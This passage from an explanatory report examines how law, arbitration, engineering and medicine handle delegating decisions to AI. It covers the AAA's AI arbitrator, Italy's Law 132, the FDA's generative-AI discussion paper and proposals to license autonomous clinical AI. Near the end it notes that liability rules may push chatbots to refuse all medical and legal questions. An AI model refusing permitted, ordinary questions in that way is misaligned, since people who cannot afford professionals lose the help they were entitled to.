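- **Who answers for it.** Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry insurance.

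The ban on case law is a fixed limit, like the exclusion of controlled substances from Doctronic's drug list. It does little harm to Garfield's clients, because most disputes over an unpaid invoice depend on whether the customer received the goods and paid for them.

The SRA describes Garfield as "not autonomous" because the client approves each step. But the client is not a legal professional. A builder owed £6,000 can confirm the invoice's amount and date but probably can't tell whether the claim form is legally sound. If no solicitor reads the form before it goes to court, the system is autonomous in the sense that matters for delegation. The SRA required closer oversight during the launch phase, but its announcement did not specify how many documents a solicitor must read, then or later. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does set numbers for human review.

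The Mazur judgment also helps explain why such a company would want a license. In England, a person without a lawyer may run her own case but may not delegate it to an unauthorized third party. A software company with no solicitors could commit an offense if a court decided it had taken responsibility for her case rather than just doing mechanical work, such as delivering documents.

### An arbitrator the parties choose

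In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private person decide it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs one of the best-known arbitration services. In November 2025 it introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties that can be decided from documents alone, as AAA-ICDR (2025) announced. Both parties must agree to use it. The AAA describes four steps:

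1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarizes each side's case, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
3. The AI analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), writes that the award belongs to the human arbitrator, who must correct the AI's mistakes before issuing it. The system is therefore decision support, despite its name. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* reports that the developers trained it on the association's past awards in similar cases and refined it with examples labeled by experts. In early tests, disputes ended 20% to 25% sooner and cost at least 35% less.

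The human arbitrator is as prone to automation bias as a reviewing physician, so it would help to know how often arbitrators change who wins or the amount awarded.

Medicine could copy the safeguard in the second step, which lets the people who know the facts correct the AI's misunderstandings before it reaches a conclusion. This check is particularly strong in a dispute because the two sides have opposite interests, so they look for different mistakes. A prescribing system could similarly show the patient a summary of her medicines and symptoms before it decides, though no opposing party would point out what she had forgotten.

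An award is worth little unless a court will enforce it. Under the New York Convention, a treaty that covers most of the world's trading nations, a court can refuse to enforce a foreign award only on a few grounds, including that a party could not present its case or that the tribunal was not the one the parties had agreed on. Er (2026) calls the AI arbitrator an "institutional delegation of judicial function" and warns that it invites due process challenges even when a human arbitrator approves the draft. A company that agreed in writing to use the AI arbitrator would struggle to object that a machine took part. It would have a stronger case if it could show that the human arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, because it had also agreed to human review.

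### May a court impose a machine?

The AAA's two parties chose their procedure, but a defendant in court usually has no choice. Under European human rights law, people can waive their right to a court by agreeing to arbitration, but only if they agree freely. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater, had not agreed freely because she had to accept arbitration or give up professional competition. Her arbitration therefore had to meet the standards of a fair trial. A small subcontractor might make a similar complaint if every large builder wrote an AI arbitrator into its contracts.

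Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue for keeping human judges even if machines decide equally well:

1. In a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgment.
2. A human judge lives under the law she applies. She could be prosecuted herself, or lose her home or custody of her child.
3. A machine can never be in the defendant's position.
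4. A machine's judgment therefore lacks something that people owe each other, however accurate it is.

The strongest reply is Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which argues that people would be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Human judges can be biased too, and their reasoning is often just as hard to inspect. Their decisions also vary widely. A 2007 study of American asylum cases found that one judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court had granted it to 88%. An applicant refused by the first judge might gladly give up her right to a human decision, and might add that no immigration judge is ever likely to be in her position.

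This reply is persuasive where there is a right answer to check the machine against. Whether a customer paid an invoice is a question of fact, and a state could reasonably let software decide small claims of this kind if the loser could have a human judge rehear the case. But nobody can later discover the correct prison term for a burglar, or how much weight a court should give to a parent's wish to move abroad with a child. Without a way to establish the right answer, nobody can show that the machine is well calibrated. Its consistency would still be an advantage, but a machine can be consistently too harsh.

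### What an engineer's seal certifies

In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal the plans for most public structures. By sealing them, she certifies that she prepared them or was in "responsible charge" of the work, and she accepts professional responsibility for it, but she does not guarantee that the structure will never fail. The model law that many states follow defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision.

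The National Society of Professional Engineers does not consider an engineer to be in responsible charge if she only reviews drawings after someone else has finished them. She must have made the engineering decisions herself or directed the people who made them, and be able to answer questions about them. The rule is aimed at "plan stamping", in which an engineer sells her seal to people who are not qualified to design the structure.

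Engineers can use software under this rule, and nearly all of them do. The engineer chooses the loads, materials and safety margins, and the program calculates the stresses. An AI system that generates a whole design from a short description makes many of those choices itself. The society's ethics board considered a fictional engineer who had AI tools draft plans for groundwater equipment and reviewed the plans only cursorily. The client found that some dimensions did not line up and safety features were missing. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI.

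Florida lets an engineer take over another engineer's plans even if she did not direct the work, but she must be able to prove that she has redone all of it, including the calculations. If the same standard applied to AI designs, engineers would lose most of the time AI saves them, unless independent software could do much of the checking.

The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, shows why the rules are strict. A steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, doubling the load on a critical connection. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings, but nobody calculated whether the new connection would hold. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Missouri still revoked their licenses, and an appeals court upheld the decision because an engineer cannot delegate responsibility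 for plans that bear his seal.

Software has also contributed to a collapse. In 1991 the concrete base of the Norwegian oil platform Sleipner A sank during a test in a fjord. The designers had relied on a computer model that underestimated the shear stress in some of the walls by 47%. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million. A more careful analysis afterwards predicted failure at a depth of 62 meters, and the base had failed at 65. The designers could have found the error before building anything, but clinicians can rarely find a wrong diagnosis before acting on it.

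### Italy's single rule

Italy's Law 132, in force since October 10, 2025, lets lawyers, engineers and members of other "intellectual professions" use AI only as an auxiliary tool that does not replace their own intellectual work, according to Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025). They must also tell clients which systems they will use and how, and Squire Patton Boggs' *Italian Law no. 132/2025* (2025) suggests putting this disclosure in client contracts. The law also leaves medical decisions to doctors.

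Article 15 of Italy's AI statute leaves judges to decide how to interpret and apply the law, as Managing IP's *New Italian law on artificial intelligence effective as of 10 October 2025* explains, and how to assess facts and evidence. An Italian court could therefore use AI to organize files or search past rulings, but not to decide even a small debt claim.

The law requires that professionals' human intellectual work "prevail" over the AI's, but doesn't explain how to measure this. If a lawyer spends ten minutes on a contract that software drafted in one, it is unclear whose work prevailed. A firm like Garfield would find the rule hard to satisfy. A lawyer who signs unread drafts could appear to comply, because an outsider would see only the signature. The law leaves further details to government decrees, according to MediaLaws' *Trust at the core*.

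The Italian rule also bars software from taking over a professional's decision, however well the software performs in testing. The American Bar Association and the English Court of Appeal let supervision vary with the risk, so a lawyer can check less of a routine task once she has good reason to trust whoever does it. The Italian approach is easier to defend for judges' decisions than for reminder letters about unpaid invoices, because the argument for a human judge does not depend on accuracy.

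### Appeal, choice and checking

The answer about responsibility is the same in law, arbitration and engineering as in medicine. These fields vary more in how much of the decision a professional may hand over, and three differences between them explain much of the variation.

| Decision | Can somebody reverse an error? | Did the affected person choose the process? | Can somebody check the answer? |
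|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewal | Only before it does harm | Usually | Partly, and often only later |
| Small debt claim | Usually | The creditor did, the debtor did not | Mostly, from invoices and payments |
| Arbitration award | Rarely | Both parties did | Partly |
| Prison sentence | On appeal, but not the time already served | No | There is no agreed standard |
| Building design | Easily before construction | The client did, the building's users did not | Largely, by calculation and testing |

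A right to appeal makes automation safer only if people use it. In England, creditors win most judgments in money claims by default because the defendant never responds, and no judge examines whether the debt is real. If software like Garfield's made an error in such a claim, it might go unnoticed. The debtor can ask the court to set the judgment aside, but she first has to learn about it and know what to do. Cigna likewise expected few patients to appeal its batch denials.

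Arbitration offers less protection after a mistake than a court does. American courts will generally not set an award aside just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. The parties accept this in exchange for speed and privacy, and two construction companies with lawyers can judge whether that suits them. Their consent justifies handing over the decision better than a patient's does, because patients often have no comparable advice and may have no other way to get their medication.

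Consent also covers only those who give it. A developer may accept the risk of an AI-generated design, but the building's future tenants have not. Engineering therefore relies on checking rather than consent. Other engineers can recalculate the loads, and a building inspector can refuse a permit before anyone moves in.

Medicine's greatest disadvantage is in checking for mistakes. In court, the opposing side has a strong incentive to find an invented case, and the council's solicitor in *Ayinde* did so without special access to the barrister's work. No opponent searches a patient's prescription for mistakes, and if it harms her, the cause may remain unclear.

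## Who could license a machine to decide, and on what evidence?

A patient cannot check a prescription the way an opposing lawyer checks a citation, so somebody has to examine the prescriber in advance. In the United States, states license the people who practice medicine, and the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell. Software that prescribes on its own fits neither system well because it is a product doing a doctor's job.

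### When software counts as a device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorized AI devices at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market as moderate-risk devices after their makers showed they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. High-risk devices need clinical evidence of their own.

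As of June 2026, none of these devices appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, identifies a possible exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, UpDoc uses a language model to communicate with the patient but follows a fixed protocol, so the model does not make the medical decision.

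In 2016 Congress excluded some medical software from the legal definition of a device. The exclusion covers software that gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. Under FDA guidance updated in January 2026, it matters whether the software supports the professional's judgment or replaces it, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. A program that suggests a lower dose of apixaban, and shows the physician the patient's age, weight, kidney results and the relevant guideline, could qualify. If the program sent the prescription directly to the pharmacy, the exclusion would not apply, because no professional could review its reasons first.

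The exclusion depends on whether the physician can review the software's reasons, not whether she does. Cigna's doctors presumably could have opened the patients' files. Software may therefore avoid FDA review because of a human check that rarely happens.

### Does a state's permission make it lawful?

Utah agreed not to enforce some of its own rules against Doctronic. The law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that this does not settle the matter, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* excerpts the article, including both of their legal objections.

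The first legal concern is that Doctronic's software is probably a medical device. If so, the company would normally need FDA authorization before offering it, even in a pilot, and the FDA has reportedly not reviewed it. The second is that, under federal law, a pharmacy misbrands a prescription drug if it dispenses it without an order from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug." Misbranding can bring civil or criminal penalties. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* reports that Gerke reads "practitioner" as a licensed human.

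Doctronic's current terms treat each renewal as the named physician's practice of medicine, so the company could answer the second objection by arguing that a licensed practitioner authorized the renewal by approving the protocol in advance. Physicians already sign standing orders that let nurses vaccinate people the physician has never met. But those nurses are licensed too, and can notice that something is wrong. No court has decided whether a physician can give a standing order to software, and Public Citizen considers it unclear whether a "practitioner" can be nonhuman.

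Supporters of state licensing reject the starting point. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model law for state legislatures, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which treats clinical AI as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A similar model law, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, explicitly separates "professional clinical services" from commercial medical devices.

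This view has some basis, since Congress has told the FDA not to interfere when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on her own patient. But that protection applies only if the device is already legally on the market. Congress also defined "device", and a state cannot exempt a product from that definition by calling it a provider. Gerke and her coauthors have the stronger argument about devices. Their argument about prescriptions is plausible but less certain, because it depends on one undefined word.

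For now, the FDA's choice not to intervene matters more than either argument. That choice does not make the renewals lawful, and a future commissioner could reverse it. A company that builds a service on it and the pharmacies that fill the prescriptions are therefore taking a legal risk.

### Two axes of risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests judging each software function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The examples below are the FDA's, as Innolitics reports them.

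| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the patient | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A single product can fall in several places in the scheme. Doctronic's software would act alone in its later phases whatever the drug, but wrongly renewing apixaban can do far more harm than wrongly renewing an allergy tablet. The scheme would therefore support requiring more evidence for some drugs on the list than for others.

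The FDA would look at what the software does in practice, so it would still treat an instruction as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor". The agency would assess whole conversations, because a chatbot that begins with general information may be giving the patient instructions by its tenth reply. It would also count unnecessary referrals as a harm, since a system could otherwise avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to the emergency department.

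*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to the standard method for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. More independence makes harm more likely because fewer people can stop an error. That holds only if supervisors do stop errors, so a regulator should not accept less evidence for supervised software when the supervisors approve almost everything.

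### Testing for competence

Regulators have usually tested software on a representative sample of its possible inputs. The FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative AI, because a patient can type anything. It is considering a "competency-based" approach, inspired by how the medical profession evaluates doctors.

In the first stage, benchmarking, the developer tests the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on many cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the permitted scope, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when someone rewords the question. Software that acts on its own would also have to detect when one of its tools has failed and stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible.

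The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms, which expose patients to increasing risk:

1. The developer runs the software on records of past patients.
2. The software runs alongside real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the software's output on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

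Before a prescribing system decided any renewals, it could be tested in shadow deployment on tens of thousands of them, with clinicians still making the decisions. This would be an inexpensive way to find common errors and some rare ones. But patients would not be following the software's decisions, so a high-risk system would still need a prospective study to measure what happens when they do.

The developer also needs a standard to compare the results with. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA mentions a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A panel is the more demanding standard, because its members can correct each other's mistakes. The median clinician is closer to what many patients would otherwise get. With either standard, the developer would need to count rare serious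 errors separately.

### Less evidence before, more monitoring after

The most consequential question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. The developer might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for signs of worsening performance.

Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favors the exchange. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change. It adds that such a study can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction, because the agency has offered a similar exchange for other devices and has been reluctant to use it.

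Innolitics is right that one study is not enough evidence for software that keeps changing. But the exchange moves risk from the company to the first patients, who may not know they are part of the test. That is reasonable for acne cream, because a wrong choice soon becomes visible and rarely does lasting damage, though it is much harder to defend for blood thinners, because an error can kill a patient before monitoring detects it.

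Updates raise a further problem. Since 2022, Congress has let manufacturers agree with the FDA on a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. This works when the manufacturer controls the changes, but many medical products run on a language model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. The FDA asks how manufacturers would detect such changes, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate for a fixed version of the model and notice of any change.

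### What the paper is not

The FDA's discussion paper does not set policy. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 but didn't issue the main guidance until years later. The new FDA paper also doesn't specify which generative AI functions are devices, or how the two scales relate to the three existing device classes.

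The comment period closed on October 19. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely. The AMA called for oversight that varies with risk.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supported the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It asked for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same product at the same point on each scale. It also opposed sharp boundaries, because companies would design products to fall just below them. Both requests are sensible, even though the Chamber's members would benefit from lighter rules.

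The Chamber also objected to the word "competency". It wants developers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when to refer a patient, without implying that the software has a person's general competence. The same objection applies to a proposal to license AI systems much as states license doctors.

### A license for software, step by step

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in JAMA on April 29, 2026. Wachter and Emanuel would disagree in public a few months later about whether doctors should check superior machines, but here they agree on how a machine should qualify. Bergman described the process in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

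1. **Examination.** The system must score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exam.
2. **Supervised practice.** It works in the clinic for a set number of patients while clinicians review its cases, as senior doctors do with trainees.
3. **A limited license.** It may then do certain things in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
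4. **Handoff.** It passes anything serious or outside its scope to a person.
5. **Renewal.** The license expires after one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers, would issue the licenses. Congress would have to create the office by statute and make its certification binding on the states, though states would still regulate matters such as scope of practice and supervision. Clinics would have to test the system on their own patients, a lesson Bergman draws from Epic's sepsis model.

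Bergman argues that AI assistants for doctors cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of doctors would still limit how many patients can be seen. Only systems that work without a doctor on each case would add enough capacity. That is a good reason to create a way to license autonomous systems, but it does not show that any system is ready to be licensed.

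### How far the comparison with doctors holds

A licensing exam can cover only a small part of medicine. Examiners presume that a human candidate has the experience and common sense to handle the rest, so they don't test, for example, whether she would notice that a prescription is in another patient's name.

They cannot presume as much about a language model, whose answers may change with a patient's wording or an irrelevant laboratory result. Doctors only have to pass, so requiring the median score would be stricter, but it would exclude few leading models. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* warns that AI is much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical exams.

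A better exam would focus on the mistakes that models make and people don't. The FDA's ten elements come closer to doing this than the medical licensing exam does, because they include rewording the question and trying to get the system to exceed its limits.

Updates also weaken the comparison with licensing doctors. Learning something new rarely makes a doctor forget how to treat asthma, but an update can damage a model's existing skills. If a developer updated its system every month and renewed its license every two years, 24 versions could treat patients on the basis of one examination. The license should therefore cover a particular version, and the developer should have to repeat at least the benchmarks after any significant update.

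In other respects software is easier to license than a person, because examiners can test it as often as they like. After a system injures someone, they can add similar cases to the exam and find out at once whether other licensed systems make the same mistake, which no medical board can do with doctors.

The supervised practice and the limited scope are therefore the strongest parts of the proposal. They require that somebody has watched the software do this job, in this clinic, for enough patients, without requiring anyone to believe that it is like a doctor. The number of patients needed depends on how rare and how serious the errors are. For some drugs, a typical clinic would never have enough, so the office would have to pool results from many clinics that use the same version of the software.

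Others who draw on medical training are more cautious about the comparison. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a proposal by Patel and Blumenthal to hold AI to the standards that doctors meet in training, though they do not treat physician certification as a "literal blueprint". Bressman, Shachar and Stern had already raised the question of licensing in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). Bressman told Penn LDI that either the FDA or a new office could handle it.

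### Licensing a company or a function

The Cicero Institute's model law would also create a license, but on very different terms. Nonalgorithmic describes the September 2026 version, under which a state would license a company as a new kind of health care provider. The company's software could diagnose and prescribe without anyone supervising each case. A new company would get a provisional license for two years, and a full one if its software performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

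If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional license based on its own sworn statement. An understaffed agency could therefore license a system that nobody outside the company had tested. Any rule that materially restricted AI providers would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor. The physician whom the company names as medical director would not automatically be liable for the software's output. That is fair to the physician, who could not check every case, but companies testing in the state's sandbox would also get a cap on damages for pain and suffering.

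In October the AMA set out an alternative framework that would authorize an AI system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", but expressly not to practice medicine. Authorization would depend first on evidence and then on the system's continued performance. The AMA had opposed AI as an autonomous decision-maker in June, but the October framework describes conditions under which AI could take on clinical functions.

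The AMA's approach fits the evidence better. A trial of prescription renewals can support a license to renew prescriptions, but a provider's license implies a general competence that nobody has tested.

### What lawmakers have done

About 40 states have passed laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight. The main proposals and laws on whether AI may act as a professional differ widely.

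| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 238, US Congress | AI could qualify as a prescriber | In committee; lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| AI Clinical Services Act, model state law | States would license companies as AI providers | Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 |
| PATIENT AI Act, US Senate | Would divide oversight of health AI between federal agencies | Discussion draft; comments closed December 1 |
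| Illinois therapy law | Bars AI from providing therapy | In force since August 2025 |
| New York Senate Bill S7263 | Would make companies liable for chatbots that give certain professional advice | Before the state senate in early 2026; lapses at the end of the year if not passed |

H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would settle the dispute over the word "practitioner" by including AI in the term on two conditions. A state statute must authorize the AI to prescribe, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorized it (PolicySoup, *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*). Doctronic's software would not qualify today because the FDA has not authorized it.

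Requiring both approvals is sound, but the bill sets no standard of evidence for prescribing. It accepts any of the FDA's usual routes, including clearance of a device as substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Once the FDA had authorized one AI prescriber, later ones might only need to resemble it. The bill also accepts emergency authorization, which requires less evidence.

The PATIENT AI Act, a draft bill by Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, covers AI products, not prescribers. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that it would specify which products the FDA oversees and which fall to the federal office for health information technology. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, which would help with frequent updates.

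Illinois instead prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with a client, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work and some support tasks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Like Italy's rule for the professions, the ban applies however well the software performs. Weizenbaum would have approved, and the risk to suicidal patients is a serious reason for caution. But the law cannot stop people from confiding in a general chatbot that nobody markets as therapy, and it gives developers of careful products no way to earn approval with evidence.

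New York's bill would let people sue the owner of a chatbot for harm caused by advice that only a licensed professional may lawfully give, in fields including medicine, law and engineering. It would not license or ban AI. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the owner from liability. The bill would give companies a strong reason to prevent bad advice, but the simplest way to avoid claims is to refuse medical and legal questions. People who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer might then lose the only advice they can get.
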